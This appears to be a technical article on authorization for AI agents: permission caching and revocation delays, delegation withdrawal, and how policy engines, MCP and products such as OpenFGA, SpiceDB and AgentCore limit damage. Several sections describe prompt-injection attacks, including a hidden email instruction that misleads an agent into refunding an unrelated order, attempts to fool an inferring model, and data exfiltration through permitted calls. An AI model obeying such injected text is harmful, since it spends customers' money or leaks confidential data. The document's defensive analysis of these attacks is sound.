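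OpenFGA has caches and a controller that clears cache entries after recent writes, both off by default. When the caches are on, each entry lasts ten seconds by default, and ordinary checks trigger the controller at most once every ten seconds. Auth0 FGA, the hosted version, always uses two layers of cache, each holding entries for ten seconds, so a deleted tuple can still affect checks up to 20 seconds after the engine first read it. Its higher-consistency mode skips both caches, but a server in another region may not have received the change yet.

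The SpiceDB figure comes from two settings described in AuthZed's *Commands*. SpiceDB rounds snapshot times to five-second intervals, and it may keep using an old snapshot for an extra half second. With CockroachDB, it also moves the snapshot time back 4.8 seconds so that nearby copies of the database can answer, which brings the total to about 10.3 seconds.

CockroachDB also lacks Spanner's guarantee about the order of timestamps. AuthZed makes all writes overlap by default to prevent the folder version of the new enemy problem. This forces the database to order the writes but reduces how many writes it can handle.

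AuthZed's *Read-After-Write Consistency* recommends that most production systems use tokens and reserve fully_consistent for a few requests. Even a fully_consistent check uses the data available when the call begins and ignores anything written while it runs.

OpenFGA is considering tokens for a future release. In the meantime, OpenFGA's *Query Consistency Modes* suggests that the application store the date of each document's last change and request higher consistency if that change was within the cache's lifetime. The sample code reverses the two cases, so a developer who copies it will bypass the cache for documents that haven't changed recently and use it for those that have. Even with the code corrected, the application has to update the date when someone loses access through an account or a folder.

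### Call rate times lifetime

A few seconds matter more to an agent than to a person. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, expresses this as a formula for the number of unauthorized calls an agent can make after someone revokes its access:

exposure = call rate × TTL.

The time to live (TTL) is how long a credential or cached access decision stays valid without a recheck. With a TTL of 60 seconds, a person making one request per second can make up to 60 unauthorized requests after losing access, while an agent making 100 per second can make up to 6,000.

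Parakhin, an engineer at Okta, treats a credential as a cached copy of a permission. Processors that keep copies of the same memory also have to deal with outdated copies when one of them changes it. Parakhin adapted solutions used in processors and compared four strategies in a simulation that measures time in abstract units, or ticks. In the main scenario, a sales agent makes 100 calls per tick, and the authority revokes its credential at the start.

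| Strategy | When the agent loses access | Calculation | Unauthorized calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease | The credential expires after 60 ticks | 100 × 60 | 6,000 |
| Lazy check | The agent checks every 23 ticks, with a delay of 1 tick | 100 × (23 + 1) | 2,400 |
| Eager invalidation | A message from the authority arrives after 5 ticks | 100 × 5 | 500 |
| 50-use credential | The agent has made 50 calls | 50 | 50 |

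The comparison slightly favors lazy checks because it calculates their result with a network delay of one tick. The scenario's settings list a delay of five ticks, which the calculation for eager invalidation uses. With a delay of five, the result for lazy checks would be 2,800.

Under the last strategy, an agent that has already made k of its n permitted calls when the authority revokes its access can make at most n − k more. It then has to ask for a new credential, which the authority refuses. A faster agent reaches this limit sooner but can't exceed it.

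The simulated results match the formulas exactly, with no variation over ten runs. This is expected because the agent makes the same number of calls in every tick, so the match confirms the arithmetic but isn't evidence about real systems.

A limit on uses also helps much less when agents are slow. In a second scenario, ten agents in a bank each had a 50% chance of acting in each tick. They made an average of 32.3 unauthorized calls with 60-use credentials, 29.9 with leases and 14.9 with eager invalidation. An agent that makes two calls a day could keep a revoked 50-use credential for 25 days. A company can avoid this by setting both limits, so that

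exposure ≤ min(n, call rate × TTL).

In a third scenario, a monitor revoked access when agents suddenly sped up to 12 calls per tick. With leases, the agents made about 2,951 unauthorized calls, because the leases were longer than the simulation and never expired. With 100-use credentials they made 16. Lazy checks allowed 11, and eager invalidation allowed 108 because agents kept working while the revocation message spread. The best strategy depends on the workload, but limited-use credentials always set a known maximum on unauthorized calls.

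That maximum applies to each capability, or separate permission, that an agent holds. If helper has one 50-use credential for reading files, one for refunds and one for email, it could make 150 unauthorized calls, and its sub-agents could make more with their own credentials. The limit also doesn't account for how much harm each call does. Fifty refunds of $200 come to $10,000, and Parakhin notes that an attacker could choose the most damaging calls.

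In the simulation, the agent asks for a new credential when the current one runs out of uses. An agent under an attacker's control might not, so in practice the gateway or tool server has to count the uses. If several servers accept the same credential, they must share the count, which may require a network message on every call and cancel much of the saving.

With a budget of one use, at most one unauthorized call per capability could get through, but every call would need a new credential. Parakhin estimates that a budget of n uses adds renewal work to 1/n of calls, which is 2% for 50 uses, 10% for ten and 100% for one. If each renewal took 53 milliseconds, the median decision time in Uchibeke's test of a policy hook, renewals for 100 calls would take 5.3 seconds with a budget of one and about 0.1 seconds with a budget of 50. The extra time would greatly slow a script that makes 100 calls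 per second. It would hardly slow an agent that takes several seconds to write each call, so a budget of one seems worth the delay for refunds.

### Old roles, attributes and tuples

RBAC, ABAC and ReBAC tend to keep their copies of permission data in different places. Suppose helper makes two calls per second and the company has the following settings when Alice loses the Acme account:

| Copy | When it changes | Longest delay | Unauthorized calls |
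|---|---|---|---|
| The acme-handler role in Alice's access token | When the token expires | 1 hour | 7,200 |
| Alice's list of accounts in an attribute cache | When the cache entry expires | 5 minutes | 600 |
| The tuple that makes Alice a handler | When a program deletes it (2 seconds) and the engine uses a new snapshot (5.5 seconds) | 7.5 seconds | 15 |

The numbers come from these settings, not from the models. A company can use tokens that last a minute, or look up Alice's roles at every call. But developers often put roles in tokens to avoid that lookup, and a service that checks only the token's signature and expiry time will accept her old role until the token expires.

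Attributes can go out of date in more than one place. Open Data Hub, an open-source AI platform, can cache both a user's groups and the policy decisions that depend on them. The cache key for each decision includes the user's groups, so a change in groups leads to a new decision, but this may not happen until the cached list of groups expires.

A single attribute rule can also combine facts of different ages. When helper requests a refund, the amount is current, but the case status might be ten seconds old and Alice's list of accounts five minutes old. The company can set a shorter lifetime for the attributes that matter most, such as a fraud hold.

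The figure of seven and a half seconds for tuples applies only while the synchronization program is working. If the program has crashed, a consistency token doesn't help, because it can't include a change that the engine hasn't received.

### When the missing tuple is a prohibition

Old data can cause mistakes in both directions:

| Recent change | What the old snapshot contains | Result of the check |
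|---|---|---|
| Someone makes Alice a viewer | No viewer tuple | Wrongly denied |
| Someone removes Alice as a viewer | A viewer tuple | Wrongly allowed |
| Someone blocks Bob | No "blocked" tuple | Wrongly allowed |
| Someone unblocks Bob | A "blocked" tuple | Wrongly denied |

The third row applies to rules with an exclusion, such as `viewer but not blocked`. A "blocked" tuple that hasn't reached the engine yet has the same effect as one that a program failed to store. Suppose the company blocks Bob from the Acme folder, which his team can view, and two seconds later an agent working for him asks to open it. If the engine uses a snapshot from before the block, it allows the call.

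Caching can also cause mistakes by mixing answers from different times. Suppose the company blocks Bob before opening the folder to his team, so he should never have access. An engine that caches the two parts of the rule separately could combine an old answer, "Bob isn't blocked", with a new one, "Bob's team can view the folder", and let him in. Zanzibar avoids this by using one snapshot for the whole check and including the snapshot's time in every cache key.

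If a company has only a few sensitive exclusions, it could require the latest data for any check that involves one.

### Between the check and the refund

Even a decision based on current data can be out of date by the time the tool runs. The gap is usually milliseconds, but it can last hours if a person has to approve the call.

*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent with two sessions working on the same file. While the first session waited for permission to write to the file, the second got its own approval and saved a newer version. When the first session's write ran, the software confirmed that the user, file, operation and permission were still valid. It didn't check whether the file had changed, so the old write replaced the newer work.

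Tying each approval to a particular revision of the file fixed this. With that change, the software blocked all 160 conflicting writes in a controlled test. The original failure appeared in one live run, which shows that it can happen but not how often.

A refund could fail in the same way. Suppose a manager approves helper's 250-dollar refund on order-88 at 2:00. At 2:05 another agent refunds the order, and at 2:10 helper's call runs. Nobody has revoked the approval, so Acme gets the money twice. If the approval instead applies only to revision 7 of the order, and the first refund creates revision 8, the refund service can reject helper's call.

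Checking the revision doesn't show whether Alice has since lost her own permission. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes checking authority and committing the action in one indivisible step, so that no revocation can happen in between. This works if one system controls both the authority check and the action. If an outside payment company issues the refund, the gateway can only check as late as possible, and a revocation can still happen after the check.

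Zhu and Wang mainly study agents that modify and copy their own software. An offline copy may still have a permission that the company revoked from its parent, and restoring an agent from a backup could also restore an old credential. Their design gives every copied or restored version a new identity, and checks at each call whether anyone has revoked the authority that version inherited. Two versions of the design gave the intended answer in all 32 test cases, which Zhu and Wang prepared themselves.

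### Withdrawing one delegation

When agents delegate authority to one another, the company also has to decide which agents should lose it when a delegation is withdrawn. Suppose helper and drafter have each delegated document reading to another agent, searcher, which has delegated some of it to a fourth agent, translator. If someone withdraws helper's delegation to searcher but drafter's remains, should searcher and translator stop reading documents?

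Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, answer that an agent should keep its authority as long as at least one valid chain of delegations still leads to it. Let G be the graph of delegations, e the delegation that someone withdraws, and reach(G) the set of agents that a chain connects to a trusted starting point. The agents that should lose authority are

reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

where the backslash means "without". In other words, an agent loses authority only if every chain leading to it used e.

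| Withdrawn delegation | Agents that should lose authority |
|---|---|
| helper → searcher | None |
| drafter → searcher | None |
| Both | searcher and translator |

A simpler system might remove every agent below the withdrawn delegation. In the first two rows, it would stop searcher and translator even though another agent still authorizes them. A less obvious mistake is to work out each withdrawal separately and combine the results. In the last row, this removes nobody, because each withdrawal alone has no effect. In random graphs, this method missed at least one agent in about 21% of 39,991 sets of withdrawals. Companies are likely to withdraw several delegations at once after a security incident, when missing an agent would do the most harm.

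A system can also remove too few agents when the agents belong to different organizations. If the translator agent belongs to another company, a system that removes only its own company's agents will leave translator running.

Liu and colleagues tested these methods on LangGraph workflows, with 25 combinations of workflow and input. In 13 of them, at least one agent had received authority from more than one other agent. Across 1,960 withdrawals, removing every agent below the delegation was correct 35.7% of the time. Removing only agents in the same organization was correct 49.0% of the time, and it missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed an organizational boundary. The researchers designed the workflows, so the rates may differ in real systems.

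VERA's delegations and withdrawals carry digital signatures, so another company can verify the result without contacting a central service. Each agent's operator also signs a complete list of the delegations the agent has accepted, to stop anyone from hiding drafter's delegation to make searcher appear to have lost its authority. With 2,000 agents, VERA took about 2 milliseconds to find who loses authority and about half a second to verify the proof. It does this once per withdrawal, not at every tool call.

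The company could apply the formula to a graph that contains only the chains that start from Alice's task, so that Bob's delegation can't keep the task running after Alice withdraws hers.

VERA determines which agents should lose authority but leaves the delivery of that information to another system. Liu and colleagues suggest adding the delivery delay to the exposure formula:

exposure = call rate × (TTL + delivery delay).

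A translator agent makes two calls per second. If its company caches permissions for ten seconds and the withdrawal of a permission takes five seconds to arrive, the agent can make up to 30 more calls after the withdrawal.

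## Calls that are permitted but not intended

Suppose every permission is current and every check works as designed. The Acme case file includes an email from outside the company with a hidden instruction to refund 150 dollars for order-77, another Acme order unrelated to the complaint. The agent helper reads the file, treats the instruction as part of its task and calls issue_refund(order-77, 150 dollars).

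| Test | order-88, 180 dollars | order-77, 150 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Helper's role includes issue_refund | Passes | Passes |
| Alice may refund this account's orders | Passes | Passes |
| The amount is at most 200 dollars | Passes | Passes |
| The Acme case is open | Passes | Passes |
| Alice's request calls for this refund | True, but not tested | **False, but not tested** |

The engine correctly allows both refunds under the company's rules. If Alice had asked for a refund on order-77, helper would have made the same call, and the engine must give the same answer to the same inputs. Adding roles or relationships wouldn't help, because the engine would still have nothing linking the call to what Alice asked for.

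That link is hard to establish for her request, because helper has to find order-88 in the case file, where it also finds order-77. A label recording each order number's source could well be the same for both.

### What a task grant leaves open

Limiting permissions to the current task works well when the task doesn't need the dangerous tool. If Alice only wants a summary, the gateway can hide issue_refund for that session. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes such session policies, which can only remove tools from an agent's usual list. But resolving this complaint requires a refund, and a grant that covers any Acme order also covers order-77.

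In the benchmark paper *AgentDojo* (2024), attacks succeeded in only 7.5% of cases when a model had to choose its tools before reading any outside data, largely because many tasks needed only to read data, while the attacks needed to write it. In 17% of cases, however, the tools required for the task were enough to carry out the attack.

A tighter policy can also limit a call's arguments, using what the agent has learned so far. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a separate language model write such a policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. For "refund the person who sent me money last week", the policy can require the agent to list the transactions first, and then allow a refund only to a sender and for an amount on last week's list.

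To test these policies, the researchers assumed that an attacker controlled the agent completely. They then looked for any permitted sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. The ranges below cover four models:

| Benchmark | Attacks blocked by a list of permitted tools | Attacks blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks on longer tasks | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

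The tool list did much worse on Toolathlon because the researchers wrote those attacks to use the tools each task needed, as the refund on order-77 does. Over 80% of the attacks that got past Sapien depended on meaning. Usually the harm was in the text of a message or file, which a fixed rule can't judge. In other cases the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a document the attacker could edit.

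Acme's best solution may be an ordinary attribute rule. If staff record the disputed order in the case system when they open a case, the rule can require call.order = case.order, which blocks the refund on order-77. But a complaint may involve several orders, or the right one may appear only in an email. Then a person or a model has to read the text and judge which refund the request calls for.

### Five attributes inferred by a model

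*MetaPermit*, a September 2026 paper, has a language model make this judgment and passes the result to a fixed policy as attributes. Before each call, the model receives the user's request, the tool's description, the call's arguments and the results of earlier calls. It then chooses a value for each of five attributes:

| Attribute | Question | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| intent_is_action | Does the user want an action or just a conversation? | true, false |
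| intent_clarity | Is the user's goal clear? | clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
| intent_risk | Could the action do irreversible harm or disclose private data? | high, low |
| intent_tool_alignment | Does the tool serve the user's goal? | direct, prerequisite, supporting, misaligned |
| intent_input_alignment | Does the request justify the arguments? | aligned, misaligned |

The policy has nine rules, and the first one that matches decides:

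1. Deny if the user didn't ask for an action.
2. Deny if the goal is incomprehensible.
3. Deny if the tool is misaligned.
4. Deny if the arguments are misaligned.
5. Deny if the goal is ambiguous and the risk is high.
6. Deny if the risk is high and the tool is only supporting.
7. Allow if the risk is low.
8. Allow if the goal is clear and the tool is direct or a prerequisite.
9. Deny everything else.

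In the paper's banking example, a user asks an agent to return an overpayment to a friend and gives the friend's account number. Injected text tells the agent to pay a different account. The model assigns that payment the values true, clear, high, direct and misaligned, so rule 4 denies it. The payment to the friend has aligned arguments and passes under rule 8. A denial includes an explanation, which helps the agent return to the user's task.

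The Acme refund is harder because Alice didn't give an order number. The model is instructed to mark an argument as misaligned if it appears only in outside content and isn't necessary for the request. Both order numbers appear only in outside content, so the result depends on which refund the model classifies as necessary. If it classifies Alice's request as ambiguous, rule 5 denies both refunds and helper has to ask her. That's safe, but Alice has to answer a question she probably hoped to avoid.

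### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo pairs attacker goals with ordinary user tasks in a simulated office, Slack workspace, travel service and bank. The researchers used 949 such pairs, plus 560 from AgentDyn, an extension with more open-ended tasks. With five attack texts for each pair, this made 7,545 cases per model.

| Model | Successful attacks, without and with MetaPermit | Tasks completed under attack, without and with MetaPermit |
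|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 26.49% → 0.00% | 62.4% → 50.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.85% → 0.08% | 62.8% → 53.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.01% → 1.50% | 45.6% → 31.9% |

The 0.08% for MiniMax comes from six cases in which the attacker's text appeared only in the model's reasoning and no malicious call ran. The smallest model did let some attacks through, so the protection depends on how accurately the inferring model interprets its input.

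Most of the drop in task completion was on AgentDyn, where outside instructions are sometimes useful. With Qwen3-235B, completion fell from 45% to 9% on the shopping tasks and from 69% to 19% on the GitHub tasks. These tasks resemble Alice's more than the banking example does, because the agent has to learn what to do from outside text.

The attack texts were also fixed in advance, which the AgentDojo paper itself calls unsatisfactory for judging robustness. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed attacks often make a defense look stronger than it is, and that attacks succeed more often when the user leaves the choice of action to outside content.

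### Can the same text mislead the second model?

One objection to MetaPermit is that an attacker could write text to mislead both helper and the inferring model, because the inferring model reads the results of earlier calls, including the email that misled helper.

The paper responds that an attacker has to produce a combination of favorable values, whereas with a model that simply answers "allow" or "deny", the attacker has to change only one answer. But in the paper's banking example, four of the five values already favor the attacker without any deception, because the user does want a payment and the tool does make payments. The attacker only has to change intent_input_alignment. The same would be true of order-77 if the model considered Alice's request clear.

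They also state that retrieved text can't affect intent_is_action and intent_clarity, because these depend only on the user's request. But a single prompt that includes the tool results produces all five values. In their test, adding an injection changed intent_is_action to a favorable value in 2.1% of calls and intent_clarity in 1.1%. Some of those changes may be random, since the model's answers vary between runs. Inferring the two values with a separate prompt that contains only the user's request would make the claim true.

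That test is still the best evidence for the system. It used 95 malicious calls with added text that disclosed the attributes and the rule for allowing a call, and told the model which values to choose. The policy denied all 95. The risk value changed from high to low in 16.8% of calls, which is enough to avoid rules 5 and 6, but the injection never changed either alignment value to a favorable one.

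Zero successes in 95 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%, and the researchers didn't adapt the injected text after each failure. The policy had denied all 95 calls before they added the injection, so the model could already recognize these calls as wrong, such as a transfer to an attacker's account. A refund to the right customer for the wrong order is harder to recognize as wrong.

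Verdicts also vary when the same query is repeated. Across 50 queries, each run 20 times with identical inputs, MetaPermit gave the same verdict every time for only 42%, compared with 32% for a model that answered "allow" or "deny" directly. MetaPermit allowed slightly fewer attacks than the direct model and completed more tasks, but only MetaPermit's prompt warns that tool results are untrusted, so the attributes may not account for all of the improvement.

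On this evidence, inferred attributes are worth having as an extra reason to deny a call, but not as a reason to allow one that the ordinary checks would refuse:

allow(call) is true exactly when the role, relationship and amount checks pass and the model finds the call aligned.

If an attacker fools the model under this rule, helper can do no more than it could without MetaPermit. Zhou and Zhang similarly distinguish information that helps an agent choose within its permissions from information that would expand them. The case file may help identify the disputed order, but it can't authorize refunds on another customer's orders.

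### Two permitted calls, one leak

Even correct judgments about individual calls can miss harm that comes from combining them. Suppose Alice may read Acme's confidential contract and may email people outside the company, and helper's role includes both tools. If helper reads the contract and then emails its terms to a competitor, both calls pass. The engine needs a record of earlier calls to catch this, just as it does when files reveal a secret only in combination.

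*Bounded Agents* describes an engine that keeps a list of the types of action taken in each session, together with a set X of forbidden pairs. It denies an action of type b if the session already contains an action of type a and {a, b} ∈ X. The paper proves that no permitted sequence can then produce a forbidden outcome, provided that

- every forbidden outcome requires at least one pair in X,
- the engine checks actions one at a time, even when several agents work at once, and
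- the whole sequence takes place in one session.

The first condition matters a great deal. With a complete list, the engine blocked all 544 data-theft cases in the InjecAgent benchmark. Removing one pair from the list let 39.9% of these cases succeed. An attacker can also add a step, for example by copying the contract into a harmless-looking file and sending that file. The engine therefore has a separate list of forbidden sequences of three or more actions.

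The record can describe the data an agent has handled instead of its actions. In *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026), a session is labeled with the highest confidentiality level of anything it has handled, and a ban on sending data outside the company lasts for the rest of the session. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* keeps such labels even after the agent gives up the permission that caused them, because the data is still in the model's context. Sub-agents inherit the labels, and only discarding the context clears them.

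That design also forbids a session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to communicate externally or change something. Applied strictly to the Acme complaint, the rule would also block the genuine refund, because helper has to read a customer's private file containing outside emails and then pay out money. The company would have to grant an exception, ask Alice to approve the refund, or split the work between isolated agents.

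### A ceiling on the damage

Permission checks can't establish that Alice wanted a call, but they limit what a deceived agent can do. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, equates the impact of an attack with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. It recommends safeguards that constrain the system's actions and don't rely on a language model.

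Suppose Acme has 30 refundable orders and Birch has 20, both customers have open cases, and the refund service pays each order at most once. If an attacker controls helper while it works for Alice, the most it can refund is:

| Refunds permitted | Calculation | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Any order that Alice and helper may both refund | 50 × 200 dollars | 10,000 dollars |
| Any Acme order, for this task | 30 × 200 dollars | 6,000 dollars |
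| One Acme order, for this task | 1 × 200 dollars | 200 dollars |

None of these limits singles out order-88, but the last one reduces the harm from the mistake. *Bounded Agents* proves that a hijacked sub-agent has no higher ceiling than its parent, provided that permissions only shrink along the chain and each sub-agent's budget counts what its parent has already spent. Without the budget condition, the helper agent could start ten sub-agents, each with a fresh limit.

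The ceiling holds only if every call passes through an enforcement point. If the case file contains a customer's password and helper can use it to log in somewhere else, the refund limits do not restrict what it does there. The policy engine and its data must also be out of the agent's reach, because an agent that can move orders between accounts can raise its own ceiling. Finally, the permissions must be current.

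The tools must also do only what their descriptions state. A rule can test the two arguments of a refund tool, but if a tool can run any program, the engine can't determine its effects from its arguments. Tiffany and colleagues disabled a general programming tool in Toolathlon for this reason.

Finally, the ceiling covers tool calls but not what the agent tells its user. The hidden text could lead helper to tell Alice that Acme has new bank details, and she might then change them herself. In the AgentDojo tests of Sapien, 36% of the successful attacks shared a single goal, which only required the agent to output a particular sentence.

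## Who runs these systems and what they have added for agents

A ceiling on the damage an agent can do helps only in companies that enforce one. Much of the public information about who does so comes from the companies that sell or maintain the engines, and it ranges from measured loads to plain advertising. By December 2026, the main systems offered the following for agents:

| System | Access model | What it offers for agents | Status |
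|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFGA | Relationships, with conditions | Guides to schemas for agents, tasks, document search and MCP servers | Published |
| SpiceDB | Relationships, with caveats | Document filtering, and a tool that restricts coding agents | Released |
| Policy in AgentCore | Attributes, which can include roles | Cedar checks on every tool call that goes through AWS's gateway | Released |
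| AWS IAM for agents | An identity, which any of the three models can use | A separate identity for each agent | Preview |
| COAZ-MCP | Any | A mapping from MCP calls to questions for a policy engine | Draft |

### Zanzibar at Google

The most detailed figures come from Google, though they date from 2018 and 2019, before tool-using agents. Pang and colleagues reported that the system stored more than 2 trillion relation tuples in nearly 100 terabytes, and that more than 10,000 servers answered over 10 million queries per second. Hundreds of applications had defined more than 1,500 types of object. The largest type had about a trillion tuples, but the median had about 15,000. The median set of rules was nearly 500 lines long, so for many of Google's applications the rules were probably harder to manage than the data.

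Other accounts sometimes inflate these numbers. AuthZed's *An Introduction to Google Zanzibar and Relationship-Based Authorization Control* reports over 10 million permission checks per second, but that figure includes every kind of query. Checks alone peaked at about 4.2 million per second in the week that Google measured.

Writes to Zanzibar peaked at 25,000 per second, or one for every 168 checks. Agents could make writes much more frequent relative to checks. If an application stores an agent's permissions at the start of a task and deletes them at the end, and the agent makes 20 calls in between, that's one write for every ten checks. Writes were Zanzibar's slowest operation, so Google's results don't show that the design would work as well with a new set of permissions for every task.

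Google also reported availability above 99.999% over three years, with less than two minutes of global downtime per quarter. Reliability matters because an application that can't reach its policy engine has to deny everyone access.

Airbnb built its own system on the same design, called Himeji. Most companies would find it easier to adopt OpenFGA or SpiceDB.

### OpenFGA's users

Auth0, which Okta owns, developed OpenFGA and released the code in June 2022. It then donated the project to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a neutral host for open-source projects. In October 2025, the foundation's technical committee voted to promote OpenFGA from "Sandbox", the entry level, to "Incubating" (CNCF, 2025). According to the project's *Fine Grained News* (2025), the committee interviewed companies that use OpenFGA for its review, including Docker, Grafana and Canonical.

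These interviews make OpenFGA's list of users more credible than a page of customer logos, although the project wrote the summaries itself. In September 2026, OpenFGA gave these figures, among others:

| User | Business | In production since | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read AI | Meeting software | April 2023 | Up to 5,200 requests per second, over 5.3 billion tuples |
| Agicap | Financial software | April 2023 | About 250 requests per second |
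| Docker | Developer tools | March 2024 | 100–150 requests per second |
| Headspace | Mental health | 2024 | 99% of requests within 10–15 milliseconds |
| Vitrolife | Healthcare | 2025 | Hourly synchronization, alongside Microsoft's Entra |

Even Read AI has only about 1/400 as many tuples as Google had. Docker's whole load is about what a single agent produces in Parakhin's example, 100 calls per second. None of these figures separates agents' requests from people's, so they show that the engine works in ordinary production but not how well it handles agents' requests.

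Vitrolife's hourly schedule may suit a staff directory, but it would be risky for agents, which could keep using a revoked permission for up to an hour.

Grafana, which makes monitoring software, replaced its own permission engine with OpenFGA. According to OpenFGA, Grafana wanted one product that could both evaluate rules and store permissions. Cedar, by contrast, leaves storage to the application.

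OpenFGA's published material for agents is mostly advice on writing schemas. Agents and tasks are object types in the schema, so a company that already runs the engine can add both without waiting for a new feature. The company also has to write the gateway code that identifies the agent and the task, and mistakes in that code can undo the schema's protection.

### OpenAI's 37 billion documents

SpiceDB's best-known user is OpenAI, through AuthZed's hosted service. ChatGPT can search a company's files in Google Drive, Microsoft OneDrive, Box and other services, and should show each employee only the files they may open. AuthZed reports that its service handles permissions for this feature, which has processed more than 37 billion documents for over 5 million business users.

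OpenAI considered building its own system but bought one to meet its launch date. It needed an engine that could copy the sometimes complicated permission rules of many outside services and handle a very large number of writes as documents arrived. A relationship engine suits this well, since Google Drive's own permissions come from Zanzibar, which is itself a relationship engine.

AuthZed wrote this account to attract customers, but it quotes an unnamed member of OpenAI's technical staff, which makes the deployment itself believable. The claim that the system maintains "permission accuracy" is harder to assess, because AuthZed doesn't give an error rate or say how long a change in Google Drive takes to reach its copy of the permissions. Until the change arrives, ChatGPT could show someone a file that they can no longer open in Drive.

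The OpenAI deployment is also for reading documents. It's good evidence that relationship checks can filter documents on a very large scale, but it doesn't show that anyone uses these checks to decide whether an agent may issue refunds or delete files. AuthZed has begun to address other kinds of tool call with SpiceBox, an open-source program that uses SpiceDB to restrict what coding agents can do.

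Other claims deserve less weight. AuthZed's introduction to Zanzibar says that organizations develop features with complex permissions 30–50% faster, but doesn't name the organizations. Auth0's *Fine Grained Authorization*, the product page for the hosted version of OpenFGA, says the product will help "mitigate prompt injection", but it can only limit the damage from a successful injection.

### Cedar rules in AgentCore

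AWS sells attribute-based checks in two forms. Amazon Verified Permissions is a general service that evaluates Cedar policies for any application. AgentCore's policy feature is specifically for agents. AWS introduced it as a preview in December 2025 and released it in thirteen regions in March 2026. The release announcement, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), doesn't mention any customers, so it doesn't show how widely companies use the feature.

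AgentCore's rules can combine roles with attributes. Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore #AWSreInvent* reproduces a preview sample that lets users with the role "refund-agent" make refunds of less than 200.

AgentCore's gateway uses partial evaluation to shorten the list of tools it shows an agent. For example, it leaves the refund tool off the list if the rules would deny every possible refund. If they would allow a refund of some amount, the tool stays on the list and the gateway checks each call.

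Developers can describe a rule in English and have a language model translate it into Cedar. This would be reckless without a check on the result, and AWS provides two. A validator confirms that the rule refers to real tools and arguments, and a second program turns the rule into a mathematical formula and looks for logical mistakes. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives several examples of what this analysis can find:

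- A rule requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", so it can never allow anything.
- One rule permits Gold customers' refunds below 100 dollars, but another forbids their refunds below 500 dollars, so the first has no effect.
- A company blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition products, then changes the exception to apply only to orders of more than 200 units. The extra condition looks stricter, but it allows an order of 73 units that the old rule blocked.

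The analysis can't check whether the facts a rule relies on are trustworthy. Another rule in the same article is meant to forbid refunds more than 90 days after an order. It takes the date from `context.input.orderDate`, which the model writes as an argument of the tool call. An agent misled by malicious text could supply a recent date for an old order and pass the check. The analysis would not flag this, because the rule is logically consistent. The rule is safe only if the refund tool compares the date with the order database. AWS's discount example handles this better because the customer's tier comes from a signed token.

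In June 2026, AWS added guardrails that check the inputs and outputs of tool calls for signs of prompt injection or sensitive data (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026)). They may catch an attack that a limit on amounts would allow, but like any detector that judges text, they can also miss one. Both controls apply only to traffic through the gateway.

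AWS has given up sole control of the Cedar language itself, which joined CNCF in October 2025 at the Sandbox level.

Enforcing a rule about an agent also requires a reliable way to identify the agent. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reports that AWS previewed a separate identity for each agent, along with a system of rule checks called Greenlight, at its December 2026 conference. Microsoft's Entra already supports separate identities for agents. These identities don't limit what an agent may do, though, so if ten agents share the same broad role, each can still do as much damage as that role allows.

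### What MCP leaves to the server

A company that uses none of these products may assume that MCP handles permissions. The protocol is widely used. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP software development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems download these kits repeatedly, so this isn't a count of agents.

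The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the current specification, makes authorization optional and covers connections over HTTP. A tool server that runs on the user's computer and communicates through standard input and output gets its credentials from its environment instead.

For HTTP connections, the specification uses OAuth. Suppose helper has a token that lets it read Acme's files, and it now wants to refund order-88 through the same server:

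1. Helper's software sends the refund call with its existing token.
2. The server refuses and replies with the scope that the call needs, such as `refunds:write`.
3. Helper's software requests a new token from the authorization server, which may ask Alice to approve.
4. Helper's software repeats the call with the new token. The server confirms that the token hasn't expired, covers refunds and was issued for this particular server.

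The last test prevents a common form of the confused deputy problem. Without it, a malicious server could use a token that helper sent it to impersonate helper elsewhere.

But all four steps would have the same result for order-91, or for a refund of 18,000 dollars. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to "implement proper access controls", but leaves the choice of controls to their developers. A server may require a special scope for large refunds, but it then has to check the amount of each refund itself.

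Step 3 also makes helper's authority grow. Under the specification, the software requests the old scopes along with the new one, so that the agent doesn't lose permissions it may need later. This saves Alice from approving the same thing twice. However, by the end of a long job, helper may have a token that covers everything it has done, and the procedure has no step that removes a scope once helper has finished with it.

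The July 2026 version also removed sessions from the protocol. To keep track of something between calls, such as a half-finished refund, a server now gives the model an identifier to send back with the next call. The specification warns that this identifier is "a name, not a capability", so the server should check the caller's permission every time. Otherwise, an agent that learns the identifier of Delta's refund could complete or change the refund. Akamai, which sells security services, argues that the new design leaves developers to build critical security boundaries themselves.

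The same version tightened the rules for which authorization servers a client should trust. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six such refinements and finds no fundamentally new concepts among them, since companies have used the same methods with OAuth for years. That is reassuring for login security, but none of the refinements addresses whose order an agent may refund.

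### Changing engines under AuthZEN

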